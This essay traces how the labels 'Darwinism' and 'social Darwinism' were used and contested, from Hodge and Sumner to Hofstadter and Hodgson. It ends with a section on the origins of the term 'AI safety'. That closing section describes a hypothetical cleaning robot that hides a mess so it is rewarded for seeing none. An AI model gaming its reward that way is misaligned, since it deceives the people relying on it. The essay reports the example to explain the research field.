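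The early eugenicists argued, roughly, that natural selection removes the unfit, but that better food and medicine had weakened it in modern societies, where the poor had more children than the rich. They believed that poverty and "feeble-mindedness" ran in families because people inherited them. The population would therefore deteriorate, they concluded, unless somebody replaced natural selection with artificial selection. Darwin gave them some encouragement when he wrote in 1871 that the "reckless, degraded, and often vicious" tended to multiply faster than the virtuous.

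Eugenicists added two things to Darwin's theory: the claim that people inherit poverty, which was a bad guess about heredity, and a different standard of fitness. In Darwin's theory, selection favours the animals that leave the most surviving young. If the poor were outbreeding the rich because of inherited traits, selection was still working, and it favoured the poor. Eugenicists needed another standard to call the rich better, and they could not get it from the theory.

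The militarists are the hardest of Shaw's groups to match with a person. He describes the alliances of the First World War as each state's attempt to profit from the survival of the fittest. But he adds that the statesmen's private opinions hardly mattered, and that a Kaiser who devoutly read sermons could carry out such a policy. If so, the militarists behaved as Shaw thought Darwinists would, without necessarily invoking Darwin.

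The geologist William Sollas comes somewhat closer. His *Ancient Hunters* (1911) describes prehistory as a series of takeovers in which more advanced races pushed aside or exterminated earlier ones. Bowler connects this view of prehistory with the ideology of empire, but he also traces it to orthogenesis and classes it as non-Darwinian, so Sollas is weak evidence that militarists were enthusiastic about Darwin.

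### Darwinism as a name for atheism

Marx had welcomed the absence of design in Darwin's theory. Charles Hodge, who taught at Princeton Theological Seminary, thought this absence was the only thing that made the theory Darwin's. In *What Is Darwinism?* (1874) he listed three elements: evolution, natural selection, and the claim that selection works without design. He argued that the first two did not amount to Darwinism, even together. Darwin himself, in his historical sketch, had credited Lamarck with evolution and named two writers, W. C. Wells and Patrick Matthew, who had described natural selection decades earlier.

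Hodge then argued that if no purpose has guided the history of life, God created matter and a first living germ and has done nothing since. For us, he reasoned, a God who does nothing is no God. He therefore answered the question in his title with "It is Atheism." He meant the theory and not the man, since Darwin still believed in a Creator.

The botanist Asa Gray accepted evolution but believed that God had led variation along useful lines. Darwin had rejected that suggestion in print, and Hodge concluded that Gray was an evolutionist but not a Darwinian. More generally, Hodge wrote that "no teleologist can be a Darwinian". Under this definition, a religious Darwinian is impossible, because anyone who finds God's purpose in evolution does not count as a Darwinian.

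Hodge was right that Darwin explained organs such as the eye without design. His argument that nothing else in Darwin's theory was distinctive is weaker, because Darwin had conceded that Matthew held precisely the same view of the origin of species. If so, Matthew had presumably left out design as well. Hodge's last step, from the absence of design to atheism, is also doubtful by his own account. He thought the rest of the universe was full of design, and gave the example of water, which expands when it freezes and so keeps the colder parts of the earth habitable. A believer could therefore accept everything Darwin wrote about the eye and still find evidence of God elsewhere in nature.

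American creationists later repeated Hodge's conclusion but dropped his distinction between Darwinism and evolution. Scott and Branch (2009), in *Don't Call it "Darwinism"*, quote Phillip Johnson, a leader of the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show the work of a designer. In 1993 Johnson asked Hodge's question again and answered that evolution in the Darwinian sense is "inherently antithetical to theism". The second edition of the movement's textbook, *Of Pandas and People*, appeared the same year. Scott and Branch compare a page from the two editions and find that the second replaces "evolution" and "evolutionist" with "Darwinism" and "Darwinist".

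The looser use of "Darwinism" let people present doubts about selection as doubts about evolution. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, the intelligent design movement's main organisation, published an advertisement headed "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism". About a hundred scientists had signed its statement doubting that random mutation and natural selection could explain the complexity of life. A biologist could share those doubts and still accept common descent, as Robson and Richards did in 1936. But the publicity that followed suggested that the signatories rejected evolution. One of them, the retired professor of medicine Bob Davidson, withdrew his name and said he found the evidence for evolution overwhelming.

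Scott and Branch also list insults, such as "Darwinian politburo" and "Darwinist storm troopers". They argue that the suffix "-ism" makes a theory sound like a creed, and that Darwin's name makes it sound like the creed of one Victorian, which would fall if his reputation did. Both worked for the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns against creationism in schools, so they had a reason to choose vivid examples, but anyone can check the changes to the textbook in print.

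### Did the theory limit its uses?

Gerratana observes that socialists and anti-socialists, democrats and reactionaries all called themselves Darwinian and argued about who had the better right to the name. Bowler says evolutionism succeeded because people could easily adapt it to different social purposes. One might conclude that Darwin's theory could support any position.

Competition, cooperation, inheritance, common descent and the absence of design are all in Darwin's books, but the books gave little support to some causes that used his name. The imperialists Bowler describes wanted each race to have a separate origin and its own destiny. Darwin's branching tree makes all races close relatives, adapted to local conditions, so these imperialists preferred theories in which each group follows its own fixed course.

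Darwin's theory limited what people could claim as fact much more than what they could recommend. A political argument from Darwin usually needs a factual premise, such as that paupers inherit their poverty or that animals of one species seldom compete. Biologists can test such premises, and have found some to be false. The argument also needs a premise about what is good or what governments should do, and for this, people who invoked Darwin mostly relied on opinions they already held. Marx, for example, had his theory of history before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Galton may be an exception, since he said he had changed his mind about design because of Darwin, but he still had to decide for himself which people were worth breeding from.

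### Thin and thick conceptions

If these political premises don't come from the theory, it seems sensible to leave them out of the definition of "Darwinism". Gould proposed such a definition, the thin conception, in 1982. Desmond and colleagues suggest that he was reacting to research on race and intelligence, which he had attacked a year earlier in *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould also had something to gain from a narrow definition, because it denied his opponents the use of Darwin's name.

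Other writers, including Hodgson, identify Darwinism with three abstract conditions: individuals vary, their differences make some reproduce more than others, and the next generation inherits those differences. By this definition, a theory about business firms could be Darwinian, but a speech praising ruthless competition could not.

Desmond and colleagues give three arguments for the thick conception, which includes ethics and politics. The first draws on the history of how people received Darwin's ideas. They argue that the supposed distorters of Darwin's science were often his greatest advocates, such as Huxley and Galton, who regarded the science and its wider implications as a single package. By contrast, when tobacco executives tried to discredit cancer research, the scientists and the distorters were on opposite sides.

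A defender of the thin conception can reply that Huxley and Galton were using Darwin for purposes they already had. Desmond and colleagues then ask why this theory is so easy to use for such purposes. They compare it with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in an isolated system tends to increase. Physicists first formulated that law for steam engines, and scientists in many fields now apply it, including some evolutionary biologists, but it has never caused a comparable political quarrel. Desmond and colleagues infer that something in Darwin's theory itself must make it easy to use in this way.

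A simpler explanation is that Darwin's theory concerns where human beings came from, who has children and who dies young. People would argue about the politics of any theory on those subjects, however neutral its content. Thermodynamics has had some political uses too. Shaw mentions members of the Adams family, the American political dynasty, who held that democracy was inevitably decaying because the sun was shrinking. The history shows that many people accepted the science and the politics together, but it doesn't show that they were right to, since even sincere advocates can draw bad inferences.

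The second argument is that Darwin's ideas are relevant to ethics. If selection shaped our moral feelings and powers of reasoning, that may affect how far we trust them, and it may help us see which habits will be hard to change. Desmond and colleagues add that the theory informs ethical decisions without determining them. One person thinks that evolution made us cooperative and that we should be, another that it made us selfish and that we should resist it, and a third that it made us selfish and that everyone benefits. Desmond and colleagues concede that their conclusion is "consistent with almost any plausible ethical or political view". But the discovery that smoking causes cancer is also relevant to ethics, and nobody includes tobacco taxes in the meaning of that discovery. The argument shows only that Darwin's ideas are relevant to ethics, which most defenders of a thin conception could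 accept.

Their third argument is that the thin conception is self-defeating. They say that an "-ism" implies a set of values. If Darwinism were only a scientific theory, there would be no reason to call it an "-ism", and those who want a thin conception should want to abolish the word. This relies too much on a suffix. "Mendelism" names a theory of heredity, and few people think it implies values. Someone who wants a thin conception could also consistently accept the conclusion and abolish the word, as some people have proposed. The argument is better as an observation about usage. Biologists can name a particular mechanism when they need to, so people who still say "Darwinism" often want to convey something more than the science.

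Desmond and colleagues regard eugenics as the crucial test. They do not think Darwin's theory justified it, but they also deny that the early eugenicists distorted the theory. Nobody then knew how heredity worked, so they consider the eugenicists mistaken rather than guilty of misrepresenting the theory in bad faith. They point out that Fisher applied his theory of selection to eugenics in the second half of his 1930 book. Even for the Nazis, they cite Gregory Radick's view that it is "equally unappealing" to hold Darwinism responsible for the death camps and to say that it had nothing to do with them.

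This is a fair account of what the eugenicists believed, though it leaves out their separate standard of fitness. It also creates a difficulty for the thick conception. Desmond and colleagues treat racist and sexist uses of Darwin as abuses outside the core meaning of "Darwinism" because they neglect how environment affects people's development. That objection is scientific, so Desmond and colleagues are using the scientific theory to decide which uses belong to Darwinism, as a defender of the thin conception would.

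Desmond and colleagues are probably right about how people have used the word "Darwinism", and a historian who assumed the thin conception would misunderstand Galton. But Gould was proposing how people should use the word, and the thin conception works better for judging whether a policy follows from biology. Even Desmond and colleagues accept that teachers might be prudent to present the theory as if it were neutral.

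### Proposals to drop the word

Some writers wanted to abandon the word "Darwinism". Black (2008) wrote in *Good riddance, Darwinism* that hearing it was mainly a sign that the speaker was a creationist. In January 2009, the year of Darwin's two-hundredth birthday, Scott and Branch asked scientists and teachers to stop using it as a synonym for evolutionary biology. They argued that the word was ambiguous between evolution and selection, and that it gave one man the credit for a science that many others had built. It also suggested that the subject had stood still, although biologists had since discovered much that Darwin didn't know, such as the transfer of genes between unrelated organisms. Teachers who used the word, they said, reinforced the creationists' claim that evolution was an ideology.

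They were concerned about the word's effect on classrooms and the public. They did not argue that it had harmed research, and wrote that scientists do not shape their research around what creationists claim.

*The semantic argument about "Darwinism" continues* (2009), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, says that those who want to drop the word have "some strong arguments". Scientific American's *On "Darwinism"* describes how critics use the word to pin Darwin's personal faults on the whole science, but sees no need to give up his name. In 2023, Desmond and colleagues reported that the proposal to drop the word had not been widely adopted. Biologists already seldom used it, creationists had no reason to give up a word that served them well, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences kept calling their approaches Darwinian.

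## "Social Darwinism", a label applied by critics

Creationists used "Darwinism" as an accusation, but Wallace and many other biologists had gladly used it for their own views. By contrast, nearly everyone who used "social Darwinism" applied it to an opponent, and the kind of opponent changed several times.

Much of the evidence comes from Geoffrey Hodgson's searches of JSTOR, a digital archive of academic journals, reported in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals* (2004). In 2002 he searched the archive, then almost all in English, for "social Darwinism" and "social Darwinist", and checked whether each writer approved of the views in question. He found the phrase in nine of the more than 42,000 articles and reviews from before the First World War. The name "Darwin" came up 2,458 times over the same period.

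Hodgson searched JSTOR again in 2023, because it now held many more journals in French, German and Italian. To leave out subjects such as botany, he counted only items that contained "human", "social" or a word like "society" or "economic". This gave him 3,306,435 items for 1880 to 1989, compared with 502,411 in the first search. He found 126 articles or reviews up to 1939 that used the phrase "social Darwinism", which was 0.016 per cent of the relevant items. Only 37 per cent of the 126 were in English, and many of those were reviews of French or Italian books.

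JSTOR covers journals, so Hodgson's search found a book only if a reviewer mentioned the phrase. He thinks he missed little, because he knows of no important English book in the social sciences from 1890 to 1950 that JSTOR's journals failed to review. The phrase was rare in newspapers too. In a 2006 essay, also titled *Social Darwinism*, Bannister reported finding only four uses in the New York Times before 1940.

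### From Paris to the First World War

The earliest known use of "social Darwinism" is in Joseph Fisher's 1877 paper on Irish landholding. O'Connell and Ruse, in *Social Darwinism*, quote him as finding nothing in the old Irish laws "to warrant this theory of social Darwinism". He was criticising the legal historian Henry Maine, but it isn't clear what he meant by the phrase.

In 1880 Émile Gautier published an anarchist tract in Paris called *Le darwinisme social*. He argued, as Kropotkin later did, that Darwin's principles, properly applied to human society, meant cooperation. He used "social Darwinism" for the views of people who cited Darwin to support capitalist competition. The phrase caught on in France, and by 1882 an Italian author had used it in a book title.

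Other critics soon used the label in other ways. The Italian socialist Achille Loria attacked social Darwinism in an 1895 book, as did the Russian-born pacifist Jacques Novicow in *La critique du darwinisme social* (1910). Hodgson considers these the most influential of the early works, and says both criticised nationalism, imperialist war and the idea of a struggle between races. Novicow blamed social Darwinism for war but noted that Darwin's own views differed.

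In 1906 the American sociologist Lester Ward went to a conference session on "social Darwinism" expecting to discuss the struggle among races and nations, but the speaker, Collin Wells, talked about eugenics. Ward told the meeting that critics in Europe used the phrase for both economic struggle and race struggle, and that the main writers on race struggle never used it themselves. Wells, however, approved of what he called social Darwinism. In his first search, Hodgson found no other article or review whose author clearly did, though he also mentions a French sociologist, Gabriel Tarde, who had used the phrase approvingly in 1884.

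A writer could easily be called a social Darwinist, even after applying the label to someone else. Novicow called Ward a social Darwinist for believing that conflict between races had driven human progress, but Ward denied being one. In the journal *Sociometry* in 1942, Joseph Gittler listed Novicow himself among the social Darwinists.

During the First World War, American critics applied the phrase "social Darwinism" mainly to attempts to justify the war. One of them, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, also argued in 1918 that sociologists should stop borrowing theories from biology. Interest faded after the war, and Hodgson concludes that it had almost disappeared by 1930. In the larger search, he found 16 items in English from the 1920s and 14 from the 1930s, and even fewer in other languages.

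### Parsons, Stern, Rogin and Hofstadter

In 1932 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the phrase a much wider meaning. In a footnote to an article on the economist Alfred Marshall, he used it for "the application of Darwinian concepts of variation and selection to social evolution". He named nobody who had done this. Earlier critics had objected to racism, war or greed, but Parsons's definition covers anyone who explains social change by variation and selection, whatever their politics. It would cover an economist who argues that good accounting methods spread because firms that use them outlast firms that don't, even though this theory involves no genes or races and doesn't imply that bankrupt firms deserved to fail.

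Hodgson thinks Parsons had academic motives and that Parsons wanted to rebuild sociology without biology and demote an older generation of American sociologists who had drawn on Darwin. Some of those sociologists were racists and others, including Ward, had opposed racism, but Parsons's definition did not distinguish between them.

At least one writer used the phrase this broadly before Parsons. Hodgson mentions in a note that Albert Keller, a student of the Yale professor William Graham Sumner, applied it in 1915 to attempts to "extend Darwinian evolution into the field of the social sciences". Keller was making such an attempt himself, so he can hardly have meant the phrase as an insult, but Parsons used it disapprovingly.

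Few critics applied the wide definition consistently. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1899 about the "natural selection of institutions", which is exactly what Parsons described, but hardly anyone has called Veblen a social Darwinist. Hodgson suggests that Veblen's socialist sympathies may have protected him from the label.

The people most often called social Darwinists today are Herbert Spencer and Sumner, who both defended free markets. Neither used the phrase, and Hodgson found nobody who applied it to either of them in English before 1933. One likely reason is that critics had mostly used the phrase for militarists, while Spencer and Sumner opposed imperialism and war.

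Bernhard Stern, an American social scientist who later helped to found the Marxist journal *Science and Society*, called Sumner a social Darwinist in 1933. In 1937 the economist Leo Rogin quoted a Soviet sociologist who thought that social Darwinism had played an important part in Spencer's theory. In 1941 Richard Hofstadter published "William Graham Sumner, Social Darwinist", an article that also applied the label to Spencer. His book *Social Darwinism in American Thought* followed in 1944 and had sold 200,000 copies by 1992. It gave Spencer and Sumner a chapter each, near the beginning, and only later turned to racism and imperialism.

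Hodgson describes this as a reinvention of the phrase. That is right about Spencer and Sumner's place in the English-language literature, but critics had already applied the phrase to views like theirs. Gautier used it against defenders of capitalist competition in 1880. Ward complained in 1907 that it was "wholly inappropriate" to apply it to free-market economics, which suggests that others were doing so. In 1920 Erville Woods connected it with "an ethics of rapacity and greed". Hodgson notes in an earlier article that some of the first critics in Europe had criticised Spencer in the same way. Hofstadter therefore seems to have revived the oldest clear meaning of the phrase and associated it with Spencer and Sumner.

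### The rise after 1944

Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, counted 49 articles and reviews in JSTOR that used the phrase between 1916 and 1943, and 4,258 between 1944 and May 2007. Part of this increase is due to JSTOR having far more material from the later period. But the share of searched items that used the phrase also rose more than sevenfold, from about one in 4,400 to one in 580.

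Hofstadter usually gets the credit for this, but use of the phrase began to rise slightly before his book could have had much effect. In his first search, Hodgson found no more than three uses in any year up to 1942, then five in 1943, twelve in 1944 and sixteen in 1945. The first review of Hofstadter's book came out in December 1944, and reviews of it account for three of that year's twelve items and seven of the next year's sixteen. The war against Nazi Germany probably started the rise, since several of the other wartime items discuss fascism. Hofstadter's influence is easier to see afterwards, since nearly a quarter of the items that used the phrase from 1944 to 1969 also mentioned his book. By the early 1960s, according to Bannister, American undergraduates were learning the idea from textbooks.

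Hodgson's explanation has changed. In 2004 he described Hofstadter's book as part of a wartime ideological effort against fascism. In 2024 he pointed out that neither Hitler nor fascism appears in the book's index, and he now puts more weight on the Great Depression and on sympathy for the Soviet Union among American intellectuals. Stern joined the Communist Party and Rogin admired the Soviet system. Hofstadter, who belonged to the party briefly and left in 1939, once wrote in a letter, "I hate capitalism and everything that goes with it." Of the 17 items that used the phrase from 1940 to 1942, four appeared in *Science and Society*. According to a 1940 Soviet philosophical dictionary, people had used social Darwinism to justify capitalism, imperialism and racism.

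This is good evidence of what Hofstadter and Stern disliked, and it helps explain their choice of targets. It explains much less well why thousands of other people took up the phrase. Of the 17 items, 13 appeared elsewhere. The counts show when people used the phrase and in which journals, but not where they picked it up or why they liked it. Hodgson also asks whether the Soviet authorities partly orchestrated the campaign, but concedes that there is "no clear evidence" that they did. The phrase kept spreading for decades after the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union ended, which fits Bannister's point about textbooks better than an explanation based on Soviet sympathies.

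Even if every use of the label were politically motivated, the label could still be accurate, because someone who hates capitalism can be right about what Sumner believed.

### Was Sumner a social Darwinist?

In the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism*, Bannister argued that free-market writers of the late nineteenth century seldom appealed to Darwin and were more often frightened of his theory. His main example is Sumner, who in an 1878 article distinguished the struggle for existence, meaning humanity's struggle against nature, from competition between people within a society. Sumner complained that socialists blamed competition for hardships that nature caused. His argument depended on Malthus's idea of the ratio of population to resources, and he knew little about Darwin at the time.

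Critics replied with ridicule. A labour activist dedicated verses to Sumner in which a tramp robs a political economist while quoting Spencer and Darwin. Sumner then made the remark still associated with him. He said that man had not made the law of the survival of the fittest and could not repeal it, and that by interfering with it we could only produce "the survival of the unfittest". Newspapers and magazines attacked him for this, including one that usually supported him. He also nearly lost his job in a quarrel with the president of Yale, who objected to his teaching from a book by Spencer. By the mid-1880s he had stopped using both the remark and the book. His *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1884) does not mention Darwin, Spencer or fitness, but one reviewer still accused him of wanting to let the struggle for existence take its course.

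Bannister originally claimed that Darwinian phrases were fairly rare in this period, but he withdrew that claim when searchable archives became available. In his 2006 essay, he reports thousands of social references to "natural selection", "the struggle for existence" and "the survival of the fittest" between 1870 and 1900. But he found that most were casual. Writers applied "survival of the fittest" to opera sets, Spanish head-dresses and yoga, and a doctor in Buffalo used it to advertise his family medicine. Bannister therefore kept his main thesis, that most of the evidence for a Darwinian defence of ruthless capitalism comes from people who were attacking it.

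Bannister may be too generous to some of the people he defends. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1889 that industrial change had produced "the survival of the fittest" as well as a gulf between rich and poor. Bannister replies that Carnegie was talking about efficiency, and that he wanted higher inheritance taxes and large-scale philanthropy. But someone can defend competition in Darwin's language and also want to tax the winners. In his remark, Sumner also says fairly plainly that helping the weak defeats a natural law, and Leonard notes that Sumner defended millionaires as products of natural selection. "Social Darwinist" is a reasonable description of those passages, but a poor summary of Sumner's work as a whole. Most of his case for free markets did not depend on Darwin, and he attacked tariffs and plutocrats as well as socialists.

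### Hofstadter's divided book

Hofstadter knew that defenders of free markets were not the only people who had used Darwin. In the conclusion of the revised edition of *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, he wrote that nothing in Darwinism "inevitably made it an apology for competition or force". He considered Kropotkin's interpretation as logical as Sumner's.

Leonard explains the difference between this conclusion and the book's reputation by describing two Hofstadters in the same book. Hofstadter believed that government planning was better than free markets and that biology was useless for understanding society, but many of the reformers of 1890 to 1915 whom he admired favored planning and were enthusiastic about biology. One Hofstadter therefore told a story in which reformers rescue social science from Spencer and Sumner, while the other recorded that some of these reformers supported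 eugenics, racism or imperialism, which he called "Darwinist collectivism".

Hofstadter's treatment of the sociologist Edward Ross is an example of the problem. Hofstadter praised Ross for refusing to regard the poor as unfit. Four pages away, he admitted that the eugenicists' data had convinced Ross, who wanted to keep out immigrants he considered racially inferior. Hofstadter treated Ward similarly. He gave Ward a chapter as the great critic of Spencer and Sumner, and said that the theory of race conflict had only a small place in Ward's work, though Ward himself had called it a large part of his conception of sociology.

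Readers remembered the story about Spencer and Sumner. Leonard found 4,236 items in JSTOR from 1944 to June 2007 that used "social Darwinism" or a close variant, and a third of them also mentioned Spencer, Sumner or both. Only 14 used "Darwinian collectivism", "Darwinian individualism" or similar terms, and eight of those were reviews of the book. Because "social Darwinism" now covered both free markets and empire, people came to assume that the same men had supported both. In 2007 the New York Times reported that Spencer had used evolutionary theory to justify colonialism and imperialism. It printed a correction a week later, because Spencer had opposed both.

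Leonard infers that Hofstadter's sympathies shaped his choice of words, but the choice itself is observable. As far as Leonard can tell, Hofstadter never called a progressive reformer a social Darwinist, even one who believed in improving the race by selection. If the phrase had been a neutral name for people who applied Darwin to society, it would have fit Ross better than Sumner.

### The case for a real social Darwinism

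None of this proves that social Darwinism didn't exist. Hodgson accepts that racist and imperialist ideas were common even when nobody called them social Darwinism. But it is hard to say what the alleged social Darwinists had in common, since Spencer wanted a minimal state and Hitler an all-powerful one.

Hawkins (1997) tried to solve this by treating social Darwinism as a world view, which people of opposite politics can share. As Hodgson summarises it, the world view has five parts:

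1. Biological laws govern all living things, including people.
2. Population growth puts pressure on resources and so causes a struggle for existence.
3. Traits that help their owners in this struggle, or in competition for mates, can spread through inheritance.
4. Over time, selection and inheritance produce new species and eliminate others.
5. These principles also explain many aspects of human culture, and perhaps all of them.

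The first four are roughly Darwin's theory of evolution, with human beings included, and the fifth extends the theory to society. None of the five is about markets, races or war. This helps Hawkins, because a free-trader and a militarist can accept all five and still disagree about who is struggling against whom.

Hodgson objects that the first belief is vague, because biology has no laws comparable to Newton's. He objects to the second because Darwin used "struggle for existence" for many kinds of difficulty, including predators and bad weather, not only population pressure. These points matter less than he suggests, because Hawkins was describing what certain people believed, and they may have had a crude idea of biology.

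Hodgson's objection to the fifth belief is better. He objects that the belief doesn't separate the claim that genes explain culture from the claim that customs and institutions themselves vary, compete and get copied. Veblen accepted the second claim, and one could accept it while thinking genes have almost nothing to do with culture. Hodgson believes Hawkins, like Parsons, disapproved of both.

Hodgson also accuses Hawkins of applying the test unevenly. Hawkins counts the American philosophers William James and John Dewey as social Darwinists but excludes Kropotkin, saying that he did not regard mutual aid as a consequence of natural selection. Hodgson quotes Kropotkin's statement that natural selection continually seeks out ways of "avoiding competition as much as possible". On this evidence, Kropotkin meets the definition. Hodgson makes a similar argument about Engels, who wrote that capitalism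 transferred the Darwinian struggle from nature to society. If both men qualify, the definition is still consistent, but the label "social Darwinist" then gives very little information about the kind of society a person wanted.

The historian Robert Young goes further than Hawkins and denies that there was ever a purely scientific Darwinism for anyone to misapply. *Darwinism Is Social* argues that Darwin's theory was part of a wider Victorian debate about nature, God and society. Young compares two of Darwin's sources. The theologian William Paley, writing for a settled rural world, described animals killing other animals as "thinnings" that kept nature in balance. Malthus described hungry tribes fighting for land in "struggles for existence", and he thought such pressure made people active and enterprising. Darwin adopted Malthus's harsher picture and, like him, saw progress in it. In the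 *Origin* he wrote of a general law that leads to the advancement of all living things: "let the strongest live and the weakest die". Young concludes that Darwinism and social Darwinism differ only in "level and scope". In a later chapter, *We Are All Inescapably Social Darwinists*, he accepts the label for himself and everyone else because he thinks nobody can describe nature without relying on values.

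Young is persuasive about where Darwin's ideas came from. Bannister grants much of this, but replies that it doesn't show that people then used the theory to defend the society that produced it. He says Darwin and most of his contemporaries backed away from the harsh conclusions their language seemed to imply. He adds that the most explicit reference to "survival of the fittest" in Young's evidence dates from 1980, a century too late. The phrase "social Darwinist" also can't help us distinguish Sumner from Ward if it applies to everyone. Bannister mentions a 1980 study by Greta Jones whose definition was broad enough to include Parsons, who had used the label to keep Darwin out of sociology.

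The philosophers O'Connell and Ruse are less interested in who used the phrase than in whether evolution can teach us anything about ethics. In *Social Darwinism* they take it to mean working out the ethical implications of evolutionary theory and applying them to society. They point out that the phrase's bad reputation doesn't show that this is always a bad thing to do, which is a sensible reason to keep the concept. Hodgson objects to their history of it, in which a "traditional" social Darwinism begins with Spencer, spreads to American industrialists and also inspires the German military command in the First World War. He answers that Spencer hated militarism, and that nobody at the time of this supposed triumph had called him a social Darwinist. The point about militarism is the stronger one, because it is odd to trace a military doctrine to a man who thought armies made the state too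 powerful. The point about the label is weaker because Spencer's views were the same whatever people called them.

### Did the label keep Darwin out of social science?

Hodgson also believes that social scientists have avoided Darwinian ideas partly because they feared being called social Darwinists, and that this "has stunted the development of the social sciences".

Hodgson's main evidence is from his own field, evolutionary economics. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published an influential theory in which firms follow routines, successful routines spread, and unsuccessful ones disappear. Hodgson points out that the theory uses variation, selection and replication, the core of Darwin's theory, but that Nelson and Winter mentioned Darwin only once, in passing. He found the same reticence in later work. A 2003 discussion by leading evolutionary economists mentions selection several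 times and Darwinism once. A 2018 collection edited by Nelson and others mentions selection only as an aside and leaves it out of the index.

These examples show that some economists used ideas like Darwin's without naming him, but not why they did so. Nelson and Winter may have worried about the label, but they could also have had theoretical reasons. A firm that learns a better routine and passes it on is transmitting an acquired trait, which seems closer to Lamarck than to modern Darwinism. They were also working in a tradition that went back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that "no appeal to biology would be of the slightest use" to economists. If they did leave out Darwin's name to avoid trouble, the label affected their vocabulary but didn't stop them from publishing the theory, which became very influential.

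Hodgson admits that the frequency and force of this fear "are difficult to assess empirically", and that he relies on anecdotal evidence that it exists. By the end of the article, however, he states without qualification that the new meaning of social Darwinism "had a major effect on the development of social science".

The order of events also makes it hard to give the label so much credit for separating the social sciences from biology. Psychologists and sociologists had begun this separation well before 1932. The psychologist John Watson was emphasising upbringing over inheritance by 1914, and Perry proposed his break with biology in 1918, when the phrase "social Darwinism" was still very rare. Hofstadter's use of the label in 1944 was partly a result of this change, since he had already concluded that biology could not explain society. After the war, Nazi crimes gave social scientists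 a strong reason to distrust biological theories of society, whatever they were called. Bannister mentions a historian who thought that fear of social Darwinism had held back genetics in the 1930s and 1940s, but this seems unlikely because the phrase was so uncommon for most of those years.

If the label strongly deterred researchers, we might also expect Darwinian work to have declined as the label spread. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman both used the idea of selection to explain how firms behave. Hodgson says that this work developed little at first, which is consistent with his claim, but became more systematic from the 1980s. Bannister found 394 uses of the phrase "social Darwinism" in JSTOR in the 1960s, 646 in the 1970s and 890 in the 1980s. In 2004 Hodgson himself saw "an explosion" in the use of evolutionary ideas, including Darwin's, by researchers who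 study human beings. The trend gives us no reason to think that the label reduced this work, though there might have been even more of it without the label.

The best-documented direct attack was on the biologist Edward O. Wilson. After he published *Sociobiology* in 1975, a group of scientists, doctors and teachers in Boston linked his work to social Darwinism and to the eugenic policies that led to the gas chambers. Bannister thinks that people who call someone a social Darwinist are treating the argument as settled, and this episode supports him, since the accusation had no bearing on whether Wilson's explanations were correct. But Wilson answered his critics and continued to publish. Hodgson found 40 articles or reviews from 1975 to the end of the 1980s that mentioned both sociobiology and social Darwinism, and only a minority of them dismissed sociobiology as a revival of the older doctrine.

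Wilson was a Harvard professor, and a graduate student might have reacted differently. A search of published articles in JSTOR would miss scholars who chose another topic, and they are the people Hodgson is most concerned about. Sumner gave up his Darwinian phrases after the attacks of the early 1880s, which shows that hostile criticism can change how someone writes. Showing that the label had the same effect on a whole field would require letters, early drafts, referees' reports or rejected grant applications in which people said they had avoided Darwin because of it, and Hodgson doesn't cite any.

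## "AI safety" among researchers

Hardly anybody wanted to be called a "social Darwinist", but many researchers want their work to count as AI safety. They disagree about what else should count, and their views often depend on where they think the field began. It has at least two plausible beginnings.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Most histories of AI safety date the worry but not the name. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces concern about existential risk to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1984 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned that if we let machines choose how to carry out our wishes, we may discover too late that they misunderstood us. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* starts its history in the mid-2000s, with discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Nobody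 seems to have searched archives for the phrase "AI safety" as Hodgson did for "social Darwinism", so there may be earlier uses than the ones people usually cite.

An older name for part of the subject was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term in 2001 for a machine whose own goals would be benevolent and would stay so as it became more intelligent. He meant the machine's safety to come from these goals rather than from a device that engineers might add to a finished machine.

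Some accounts credit the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in 2011, when he gave a conference paper called "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He thought researchers should stop trying to build machines that make moral decisions and instead look for ways to prove that a machine would stay safe even while it improved itself. Yampolskiy borrowed his vocabulary from engineering, but he was worried about much the same machines as Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used similar vocabulary for a similar worry in 2012, when he said that in pessimistic moments an "AI accident" seemed to him a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer.

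"Safety" is a more modest word than "friendliness", and some people who worry about extinction dislike it for that reason. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that today's AI systems are already safe if the word only means that they will not end the world. A safe system that is also powerful enough to matter is much harder to build. According to the post, the goal is to use AI to bring about a nearly optimal future without killing everybody, rather than to "prevent all harms from AI". This goal is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant by "Friendly AI" than to what an engineer means by "safe".

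### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave the field an early technical agenda. They focused on accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away. It has to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. What it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory.

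In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller regard this agenda as a practical version of the concerns of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They connect the broken vase with Bostrom's story about a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else in the process. They also connect the owner's limited time with the problem of supervising a machine more intelligent than its supervisors.

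But Amodei and his colleagues also wrote that a useful discussion of accidents did not require such extreme scenarios. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, use the paper as one starting point for a review that places AI safety within ordinary engineering. Both readings are reasonable, because the robot and the paperclip machine both go wrong when their instructions leave out something people care about. A researcher could therefore work on the 2016 agenda without deciding whether extinction was likely.

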